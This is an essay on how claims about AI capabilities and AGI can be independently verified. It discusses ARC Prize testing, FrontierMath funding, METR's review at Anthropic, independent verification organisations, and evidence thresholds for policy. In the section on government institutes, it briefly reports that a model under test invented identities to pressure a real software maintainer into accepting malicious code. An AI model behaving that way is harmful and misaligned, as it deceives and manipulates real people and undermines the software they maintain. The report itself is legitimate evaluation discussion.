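| The number of runs and attempts | The best result passes for a typical one |
| Access for outside testers | Everyone has to take the developer's word |

Even with all of this, a second run will rarely give the same score, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Testers should say in advance how large a difference they will accept. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets such a limit on the difference between an open-source entry's scores on public and hidden puzzles. The limit is 10 points on the first version of ARC-AGI, and HRM's 9-point drop was just within it. On the second version, where the two sets of puzzles are more evenly matched, the limit is 3 points.

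A fixed version of the model also has to remain available. Once a company retires a model, nobody can repeat the test, and the logs are the only evidence left. Outsiders can use them to check the scoring and look for signs of cheating, but they can't ask the model new questions.

When outsiders test a closed model, they have to send it the hidden questions, which could then leak. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep any of this data. It also tracks the gap between models' scores on public and hidden puzzles. If the gap narrows over time, the hidden puzzles may have leaked. This is a sensible warning sign, but with only about 100 puzzles, chance could easily hide a change of several points or produce one.

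### Reporting standards, and how well testers follow them

ARC Prize's policy is among the more demanding reporting standards in use. For the first two versions of its benchmark, ARC Prize publishes each model's outputs, running times, costs and scores on individual public puzzles. For the third, it publishes replays of the games and labels the harness. It also promises to explain why it omits any reasoning level, declare any tools it gives a model, and publish results within 30 days of a model's public release. It discloses its donors because they may have a stake in the scores.

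The policy's main weakness is statistical. Relying on single runs keeps costs down but leaves readers unable to tell a small improvement from luck.

ARC Prize does not always follow its own rules. It overspent on the Astra runs and let HRM's second test exceed the 12-hour limit by 35 minutes. Neither departure seems to have distorted a result, and readers can see both because ARC Prize published the costs and times. It also failed to label the harness for the November 2026 scores, which is more serious.

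Standards elsewhere are less settled, as NIST acknowledged in early 2026, and testers often skip even the basics. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, even though the calculation takes a minute and needs no secret information. Companies' launch announcements may well be worse. OpenAI's technical document for Astra left out the number of questions in its hallucination test, so readers could not work out the margin of error.

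### A proof that anyone can check

Some claims take so little work to check that reporting standards hardly matter. One is the solution to the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic posted on December 2, 2026. The problem concerns *operators*, rules that move every point in a space in a regular way. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. They wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a kind of space with infinitely many dimensions, keeps some smaller part of that space in place in the same sense.

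People had tried to solve the invariant subspace problem before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes. A few days later, someone found a gap in the argument that Gallardo and Cowen could not close, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had solved a related problem in the 1980s, also posted a proof that the answer was yes. Three years later, other mathematicians had still not validated it.

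Anthropic's five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator that serves as a counterexample. The paper came with a proof written in the proof-checking program Lean. Within four days, an outside group had rebuilt the Lean proof on its own computer, and three separate checkers had accepted it (Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026)). The audit also confirmed that the proof relied on only three standard axioms.

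Using several checkers is worthwhile because one may have a bug. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that Lean could accept a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had recently completed a real formal proof of the same theorem, about 13 million lines long, and reports that it used two independent external checkers. The invariant subspace proof uses Lean 4.34.1, which came after the fix.

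No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Anthropic acknowledges this in its files, which list small differences between the paper and the code, such as a factor of two in one estimate. A person has to compare the statements, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces rather than the broader class of spaces for which mathematicians had known the answer since the 1980s. As a control, it also removed one necessary condition. This made the statement false, and the proof failed, as it should.

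All this confirms the theorem, but not how much of the work the AI did. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the proof on November 14, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. Nine days earlier, Claude had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related problem. The paper properly credits that work, but Lean cannot check this history. These details don't matter for using the theorem, but anyone who cites it as evidence that AI can do research alone needs to see the logs.

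### An enzyme that is harder to judge

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system with repeated DNA sequences like those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knew what the new system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) reported that about 950 agents searched a massive DNA database, and called the work a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own.

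Within days, a scientist questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched that work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

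Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as the team's unpublished work. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

The announcement combined several claims, and each needs different evidence.

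| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA pattern exists | A fresh search of the same database | Anyone with the data and the skills |
| The enzymes do something useful | Laboratory experiments | A well-equipped laboratory |
| The finding was new | Published papers, and dated records of other teams' unpublished work | Outside experts, if those teams share their records |
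| Claude did not use the Copenhagen work | Training data and records of who read the conversations | An auditor with access to Anthropic |
| The agents needed little guidance | Every instruction people gave them, including in failed searches | Only Anthropic, unless it releases the logs |

If the two teams worked independently, the match makes the pattern more likely to be real, but it also makes the discovery less new. If information passed from one team to the other, the match is much weaker confirmation. Biologists cannot tell from the sequence data which happened.

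It would be easier to test the agents' autonomy with a new search than to reconstruct the old one. Anthropic could publish a short instruction in advance, then give it to its agents along with DNA that no laboratory has analysed. An outside observer would record every message a person sends them. If the agents found several new enzyme systems this way, that would be good evidence that they need little guidance, even if the Copenhagen team turned out to have found the original system earlier.

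## Who can check a claim without a stake in the answer?

An outside observer could watch Anthropic's agents search for enzymes only if the company agreed. The company might also choose the observer, pay for the work and decide how much the public could read, any of which could give the observer a reason to prefer one answer. Reviewers with no stake at all are hard to find, because even unpaid reviewers may hope to be given access again, and people with no connection to the field may not understand the work. Even the chair of the Human Brain Project's mediation committee came from an institute that later took over the project's scientific leadership.

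### The AGI panel

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the two companies therefore needed a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter.

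OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have defined AGI by profit. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an agreement they made the previous year, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made sense as a commercial term because it protected Microsoft's rights until those investors could expect their full return. But profit is a very poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product, while a true AGI with many cheap competitors might earn very little. The definition also depended on what the systems were able to earn, so someone would have had to forecast the profits.

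OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early, since a declaration would cut back Microsoft's rights. The independent expert panel the two companies announced in October 2025 was supposed to deal with this problem. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had published no clear definition, no criteria and no names, and concluded that the companies with the most at stake would make the decision.

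OpenAI would have gained from a finding that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft from a finding that it hadn't, so each had a reason to block a panel that favoured the other. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. A panel chosen that way might have been fair to both companies, but customers and regulators still wouldn't have known what its verdict meant.

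The companies' leaders didn't seem to take the term very seriously either. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in February that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist also aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder reports that they planned to "define what that means" when the time came, so no panel could check the result against a definition set in advance.

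The panel apparently never met. It had nothing to do until OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI had not formally done so when the April 2026 terms replaced the arrangement. There is no public record of its members or rulings. Making the payments independent of technical progress was sensible for two companies with opposite interests in how a vague term was applied. It also meant nobody learned how a group of experts would decide whether a machine was AGI when billions of dollars depended on the answer.

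### A maths test and its secret sponsor

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath from new, unpublished problems so that models could not have seen them in training. Earlier models scored under 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model scored just over 25%.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but its contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The wider public learned of the arrangement when an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems for the test had not known about it. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, under a "verbal agreement" not to train on them.

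OpenAI's access to the problems is more worrying than its funding. The funding did not make the score false, and somebody has to pay mathematicians to write hard problems. With access, even a company that kept its promise could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to find out which kinds of mathematics the model needs more training in. Because the agreement was verbal, outsiders cannot check whether it forbids this. When Meyer wrote in January 2025, OpenAI had not said whether it had used its access in training o3.

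Epoch AI had one good safeguard, a set of problems it had kept from OpenAI. If a model does much worse on those than on the problems OpenAI could see, it has probably benefited from the access. The precision of this check depends on the number of problems. With 50, a score of 25% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the check could detect gross cheating but not a modest advantage.

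Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". The evidence does not establish that OpenAI manipulated the result, but hiding the funding was a mistake even for the company, because it gave people a reason to doubt a score that may have been genuine. OpenAI still included FrontierMath in its launch table for Astra in September 2026.

### ARC Prize and its donors

ARC Prize also takes money from the companies it tests, but it discloses this. When it launched its verification programme, it announced that five AI labs would sponsor ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which labs compete. The sponsorship was to pay for better games, technical infrastructure and wider use by researchers.

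ARC Prize's rules are meant to keep financial interests from influencing its decisions. Under its testing policy, it gives sponsors no special access to hidden tasks and does not delay or edit results at their request. Staff and board members must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any lab whose models they test. Anyone with such an interest stays out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results.

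The policy also describes an academic panel that provides outside oversight. When ARC Prize formed the panel, it named four professors and said they would "audit and validate" its methods. The current policy lists three of them and narrows their role to reviewing the general approach, not every individual result, so they could easily miss a mistake like the unlabelled harnesses in the November 2026 scores. ARC Prize itself also recruits the panel, and if someone cheats, its board recommends the penalty after taking the panel's advice.

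Testing is expensive, which makes complete financial independence difficult. ARC Prize describes itself as a small nonprofit that cannot test every model, and it accepts free computing credits from labs. It also has a stake in high scores on its games seeming important, because people pay attention to it as long as they do.

This reviewer's conduct is reassuring. It published Astra's 62.7% alongside the 99.9%, declined to call the model AGI, and showed that the brain-inspired part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model contributed little. Every reviewer claims to be independent, so the claim is almost no evidence of independence. A record of publishing results that disappoint developers is much better evidence.

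### METR inside Anthropic

Epoch AI and ARC Prize see little of what happens inside a company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI, saw far more at Anthropic in 2026. It wanted to know how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. This matters for promise claims because AI that helps build its successor could bring AGI sooner.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the review between August 12 and October 29, using the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR decided its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything not already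 public.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

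METR also had evidence that the public cannot see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible, because if METR is right, publishing the details might speed up the process it is worried about. But a company that wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is the real one.

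METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Epoch AI had no comparable right when its contract kept OpenAI's funding secret. Readers of METR's report at least know what is missing and can lower their confidence.

The access produced information that no outsider could have found. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave a different impression from the private one.

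An outsider was also useful for judging employees' beliefs. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone can write code 12 times faster and still have to wait days for a training run, so the company as a whole may speed up far less.

METR has been willing to publish criticism. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review of the company's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. (On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.) In May, METR (2026) had written of an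 earlier Anthropic report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One of its complaints was that a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions was little evidence about the overall risk.

Still, the arrangement had several weaknesses. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer. That person turned it down, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

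Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's critical reviews are a good answer to the suspicion that friendship decides its verdicts, but they don't address the concern about its authority, since Anthropic can ignore a critical review or end METR's access.

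In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and that METR will publish its results. This access should let METR see more, but it still depends on Anthropic's permission.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the November assessment moved many people towards earlier dates for powerful AI. They were relying mostly on METR's judgement, and METR was relying mostly on Anthropic's data. METR's estimate and Anthropic's own statements are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

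Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks talk of "verifying" is premature in such cases because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" is closer to checkable than most, but the answer still depends on which measure of progress a reviewer chooses.

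### Lighthill, an outsider who doubted too much

One option is to choose a reviewer with no close ties to the field. In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council, a public funder of university science, wanted an independent view of AI research because it was receiving more and more applications to fund it. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for studying how fluids flow.

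Lighthill's report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), set out to describe "how AI appears to a lay person after two months". Lighthill spent those months reading papers and discussing the subject with researchers, in person and by letter. He divided the field into advanced automation, such as machines for industry; the use of computers to study the brain; and the building of robots and other general-purpose programs, which was supposed to connect the other two. He thought that the first two were worthwhile on their own, that the third had failed to connect them, and that nothing in the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

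Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. If a robot has ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. He thought the programs that avoided the explosion did so because people had given them detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

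The council cut its support, and for about a decade only a few British universities did much AI research. Substantial funding returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey programme, a response to a large Japanese computing project. The report gave officials a respectable reason for the cuts, but it was probably not the only cause.

Researchers objected at once, and the council published several replies alongside the report. One came from Donald Michie of Edinburgh, whose group was then building Freddy, a robot that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. Michie and the American AI pioneer John McCarthy also debated Lighthill on BBC television. In a review published in 1974, McCarthy argued that the three categories left out the work most AI researchers were doing, studying how problems can be solved, whether by brains or by machines. Researchers had known about the combinatorial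 explosion from the start, and much of their work was finding ways round it. McCarthy conceded, though, that the field had serious deficiencies.

Lighthill was right that researchers had made promises they could not keep and that the methods of 1973 did not scale up to large problems. But his verdict on those methods was extended to the goal itself. Later systems got around the combinatorial explosion largely by learning from data which possibilities were worth considering, and two months of reading in 1972 gave him little reason to expect that. He also didn't specify what result should make the council reconsider, so the cuts had no natural end point.

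Reviewers from outside a field avoid some conflicts of interest, but they may lack the knowledge needed to judge its claims. Most members of the Human Brain Project's jury were not neuroscientists, and the jury was too credulous. Lighthill, who was not an AI researcher, was too skeptical of AI. The council was right to print the replies to his report, because readers could compare his view with the objections of people in the field, but this didn't save the funding.

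### What government institutes can do

Government testers don't sell AI models, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that private groups lack. Their access depends on the law. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it is not a regulator and relies on developers to cooperate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is in much the same position.

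A government's powers can also disappear quickly. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order requiring companies to give the government safety-test results before releasing new models, as Meyer reported. The government's review of Astra the following year was voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has these powers to enforce the Act's duties on matters such as safety and documentation, not to judge whether a company's latest model is AGI. A government laboratory can test whether a model can break into a protected network, but to test for general intelligence it would first need a definition, which testing can't provide.

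Governments also have stakes in the answer. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose mission includes promoting American business. Testing can be risky too. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of the British institute's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

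Some official reviewers also have ties to private ones. METR lists the British institute as a partner, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This spreads scarce expertise, but because these bodies may share methods and blind spots, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Independent verification organisations

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a system of *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) meant to solve several of these problems together. An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. The table compares the proposal with the earlier arrangements.

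| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | What the reviewer sees | What the public sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI panel | Never disclosed | Never disclosed | Never disclosed | A yes would have ended payments and some rights |
| Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | OpenAI paid for the benchmark | Answers to problems kept from OpenAI | Scores, but not the funding until o3's unveiling | Nothing binding |
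| ARC Prize | Appoints itself, with donors that include AI labs | Answers and moves, but not the inside of the model | Scores, costs and replays | A place on a leaderboard |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic agreed to the review and paid no fee | Internal data and interviews | Conclusions, with most of the best evidence redacted | Nothing binding |
| Lighthill | Britain's research council | Papers, letters and conversations | The full report and replies | Funding cuts |
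| IVO (proposed) | A separate fund chooses and pays, using company fees | Evidence that an oversight body approves | A structured summary | Corrections and retesting, with regulators or courts if needed |

The proposal's funding rules address a conflict of interest seen in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the reviewer. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of their products since 1992. Under the proposal, reviewers would still depend on the industry's money, but no company could move its fee to another reviewer because it disliked a result. IVOs also could not sell a company advice on fixing the problems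 they had found.

Before testing, an IVO would record its question, methods and the evidence it needed. If the company refused to supply something, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by hiding data.

The full report would go only to the company and the oversight body, so the public would still see just a summary. Readers of the Anthropic assessment might have learned no more under this system than they did. But the oversight body, which would have authority over both sides, would have seen the hidden evidence, and Anthropic could not have decided alone which material findings to suppress.

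The paper's most useful idea for judging claims about AGI is the *evaluation boundary*, which would limit a finding to the system and conditions that the IVO examined. The record would specify the version and its components, permitted uses, users, data and tools, human oversight, and anything the reviewers left out. If the developer updated the model or a customer used it for something else, the old finding would not automatically apply.

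For Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3, such a record might show that one version of the model, in the Provider Adapter and at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9% in a single run on a set of turn-based games. A company could not honestly use this result to advertise performance in the standard harness, let alone an "AGI era". Under the same rule, Andregg could not have applied the brain model's 91% to a fly with a body.

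Kalkar and colleagues want findings by independent verification organizations (IVOs) to concern a defined service or decision process, never a model family in the abstract. Under this rule, no IVO could certify a model as AGI, because a claim of generality extends beyond any one service or process. An IVO could verify that the model did a certain company's bookkeeping as well as the staff did, and other IVOs could check translation or laboratory work. Someone else would have to decide how many such findings, from how wide a sample of work, were enough to establish generality.

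Reviews can also take too long. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as the gap between ARC Prize's results for Astra and for GPT-6.2. If every new version needed a review of that length, many findings would describe models that had already been replaced. Retesting only what an update was likely to change would help, but the developer would have to disclose what it had changed.

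The four people who wrote the proposal have a stake too. All belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and some also work for firms in the field, so a law requiring more evaluation could bring their organisations work. They disclose these affiliations, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to certify evaluators yet and that many of the test methods lack good evidence of validity.

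American states have started to pass laws on independent verification of AI. In September 2026, California created an official designation for independent verification organizations but did not require anyone to hire one. Connecticut approved a pilot with up to five of them. Illinois went furthest and required large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. But both the Illinois law and the federal bill concern catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks. A developer that passed its Illinois audit could still claim to have built AGI without the law requiring anyone to check the claim.

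## Should policy wait until a claim is verified?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still thought the speed-up it was measuring might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Officials often have less time than that, or face a claim no outsider can check, but must still decide whether to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. One Giant Leap's summary of the report, *The AI evidence dilemma*, explains that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough evidence has its own risks.

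### The case for waiting

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind it. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group returned to the subject in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in the journal *Science*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, help establish what scientists agree on.

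Politicians have made the same argument. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future risks from AI, and said policy must rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress from California had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Five of Bommasani's original group later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group prepared in discussion with Newsom.

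Waiting can save a great deal of money. When the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in January 2013, Markram had not published a full account of his earlier work on rat brains. That account came out in October 2015 and described a model of 31,346 rat neurons. By waiting for it, the Commission could have judged that model rather than a promise about the human brain's 86 billion neurons.

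Waiting also gives officials time to find advice from people who don't profit from the claim. A company that says it is close to AGI holds most of the evidence and employs many of the people who understand it, so an official in a hurry will probably ask the company what to do. The company can then recommend subsidies for itself, or a licensing system that it can afford and smaller rivals can't.

Hasty rules may also solve the wrong problem. A government that believed Markram's forecast of fewer animal experiments might have closed laboratories that medicine still needed. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep their existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, but he is right to ask how much risk AI adds. If a chatbot gives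 instructions for making a poison that are already in any library, a law against the chatbot will do little to make people safer.

### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding a high standard of proof can make the proof harder to get. Companies control much of the evidence about their own systems. In February 2023, Microsoft's new assistant, Bing Chat, threatened some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that discourages engineers from describing a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could show them to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have less written evidence to show a regulator when a product is dangerous.

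A good safety record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected warnings about the tenth.

Some people ask for more evidence because they want to prevent action. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told the U.S. Congress that it should "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print this alongside a 1990 argument against climate policy and the 2024 letter to Newsom, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay and later regretted it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

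"Always" is too strong. Mathematicians insist on proof, but this caused little delay when Alpöge announced one for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Williams reported that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks, because people use the same words to doubt claims that are false. The paper's historical examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and the warnings were right in all four. Someone who studied only projects like the Human Brain Project would conclude that officials ask for too little proof.

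Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had undisclosed business ties. The authors should have disclosed these ties, which give readers reason to examine the argument more carefully but don't make it wrong.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani's group wanted strong evidence for "highly committal" policies, but also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they argue that poor understanding is a reason to hurry with *process regulation*, which governs how developers work. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels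 is process regulation.

The main dispute is whether the law should force companies to produce evidence now. Casper and colleagues list 15 ways to do this, such as registering advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. Their case is the stronger one, because companies that report voluntarily can leave out whatever makes them look bad. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the European Union had enacted an incident-reporting requirement as of February 2025.

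### How sure is sure enough?

Both sides are partly right because different policies need different amounts of evidence, and a simple rule can show how much. Suppose that acting costs *C* whether or not a claim is true, and prevents a loss *L* if it is true. If the probability that the claim is true is *p*, the average loss from doing nothing is *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

$$p\times L>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

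Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide when a council should grit its roads. If gritting costs 1 and an icy night without it costs 50 in accidents, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice exceeds 2%. If the accidents would cost only 3, it should grit only when the chance exceeds 33%.

Imagine a developer says its new system can do most office work without supervision, and a government is considering two responses. The first, making companies report serious failures by such systems, would cost €10 million over five years and prevent €500 million of damage if the claim is true. The second, rebuilding the government's own administration around the system, would cost €1 billion and save €3 billion if the claim is true. For this second response, *L* is the saving the government would miss by doing nothing.

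The table uses the probabilities from the earlier Bayes' rule example, in which a claim started at a probability of 1% and a true claim was ten times more likely than a false one to pass each independent test.

| Evidence | Chance that the claim is true | Incident reporting (needs 2%) | Billion-euro programme (needs 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement alone | 1% | Wait | Wait |
| One test passed | 9% | Act | Wait |
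| Two independent tests passed | 50% | Act | Act |

After one test, the claim is still probably false, but the reporting rule would cost €10 million and prevent €45 million of damage on average. The programme would cost €1 billion and save €270 million on average. An official could therefore support the rule and reject the programme without contradiction.

Even a cheap policy has to be effective. If companies hid most failures and the reporting rule prevented only a tenth of the damage, *L* would fall to €50 million and the required probability would rise to 20%, so one test would no longer be enough. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, but it should be compared only with the part of the danger that the paperwork would remove.

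Policy decisions can imply a probability even when nobody writes one down. An official who refuses to spend €10 million to prevent €500 million of damage is acting as if the probability of that damage were below 2%. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate predictions. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a rough range is often enough for a decision. Anyone who thinks the developer's claim has a 5% to 20% chance of being true should support the reporting rule and reject the programme.

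The rule is much less useful when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is the end of humanity, *C*/*L* is so small that a probability indistinguishable from zero seems to justify almost any expense. Officials then need to ask whether the policy would prevent the disaster and whether it could cause another.

### Decisions that can be undone

Besides acting now or never acting, officials can often run a test first. Suppose the government thinks the developer's claim has a 40% chance of being true. That is above the 33% needed to break even, and starting the programme immediately would gain €200 million on average (40% of €3 billion, minus €1 billion). The government could instead spend €20 million on a one-year pilot in a single department. If the pilot reliably showed whether the claim was true, the government would pay for the full programme only if it was going to work, and the average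 gain would be €780 million.

Delay has a cost, but in this case it would have to be very large to justify starting at once. If starting a year late cut the programme's savings from €3 billion to €2.5 billion, the pilot would still gain €580 million on average. Starting at once would be better only if the delay cut the savings to less than €1.55 billion.

Waiting is riskier when the harm could happen in the meantime. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim is true, a test will settle the question in a year, and if the claim is true there is a 30% chance that the whole €500 million of damage will happen before then. The best choice then depends on whether the government can stop paying for the reporting rule:

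- **If it must pay the whole €10 million at the start,** waiting is slightly better. It costs about €7.9 million on average, nearly all of it from damage during the year.
- **If it pays €2 million a year and can cancel,** acting now is much better. It pays €2 million for the first year and continues only if the test confirms the claim, which costs €2.4 million on average.

The evidence and the danger are the same in both cases. What changes the answer is whether the government can change its mind cheaply.

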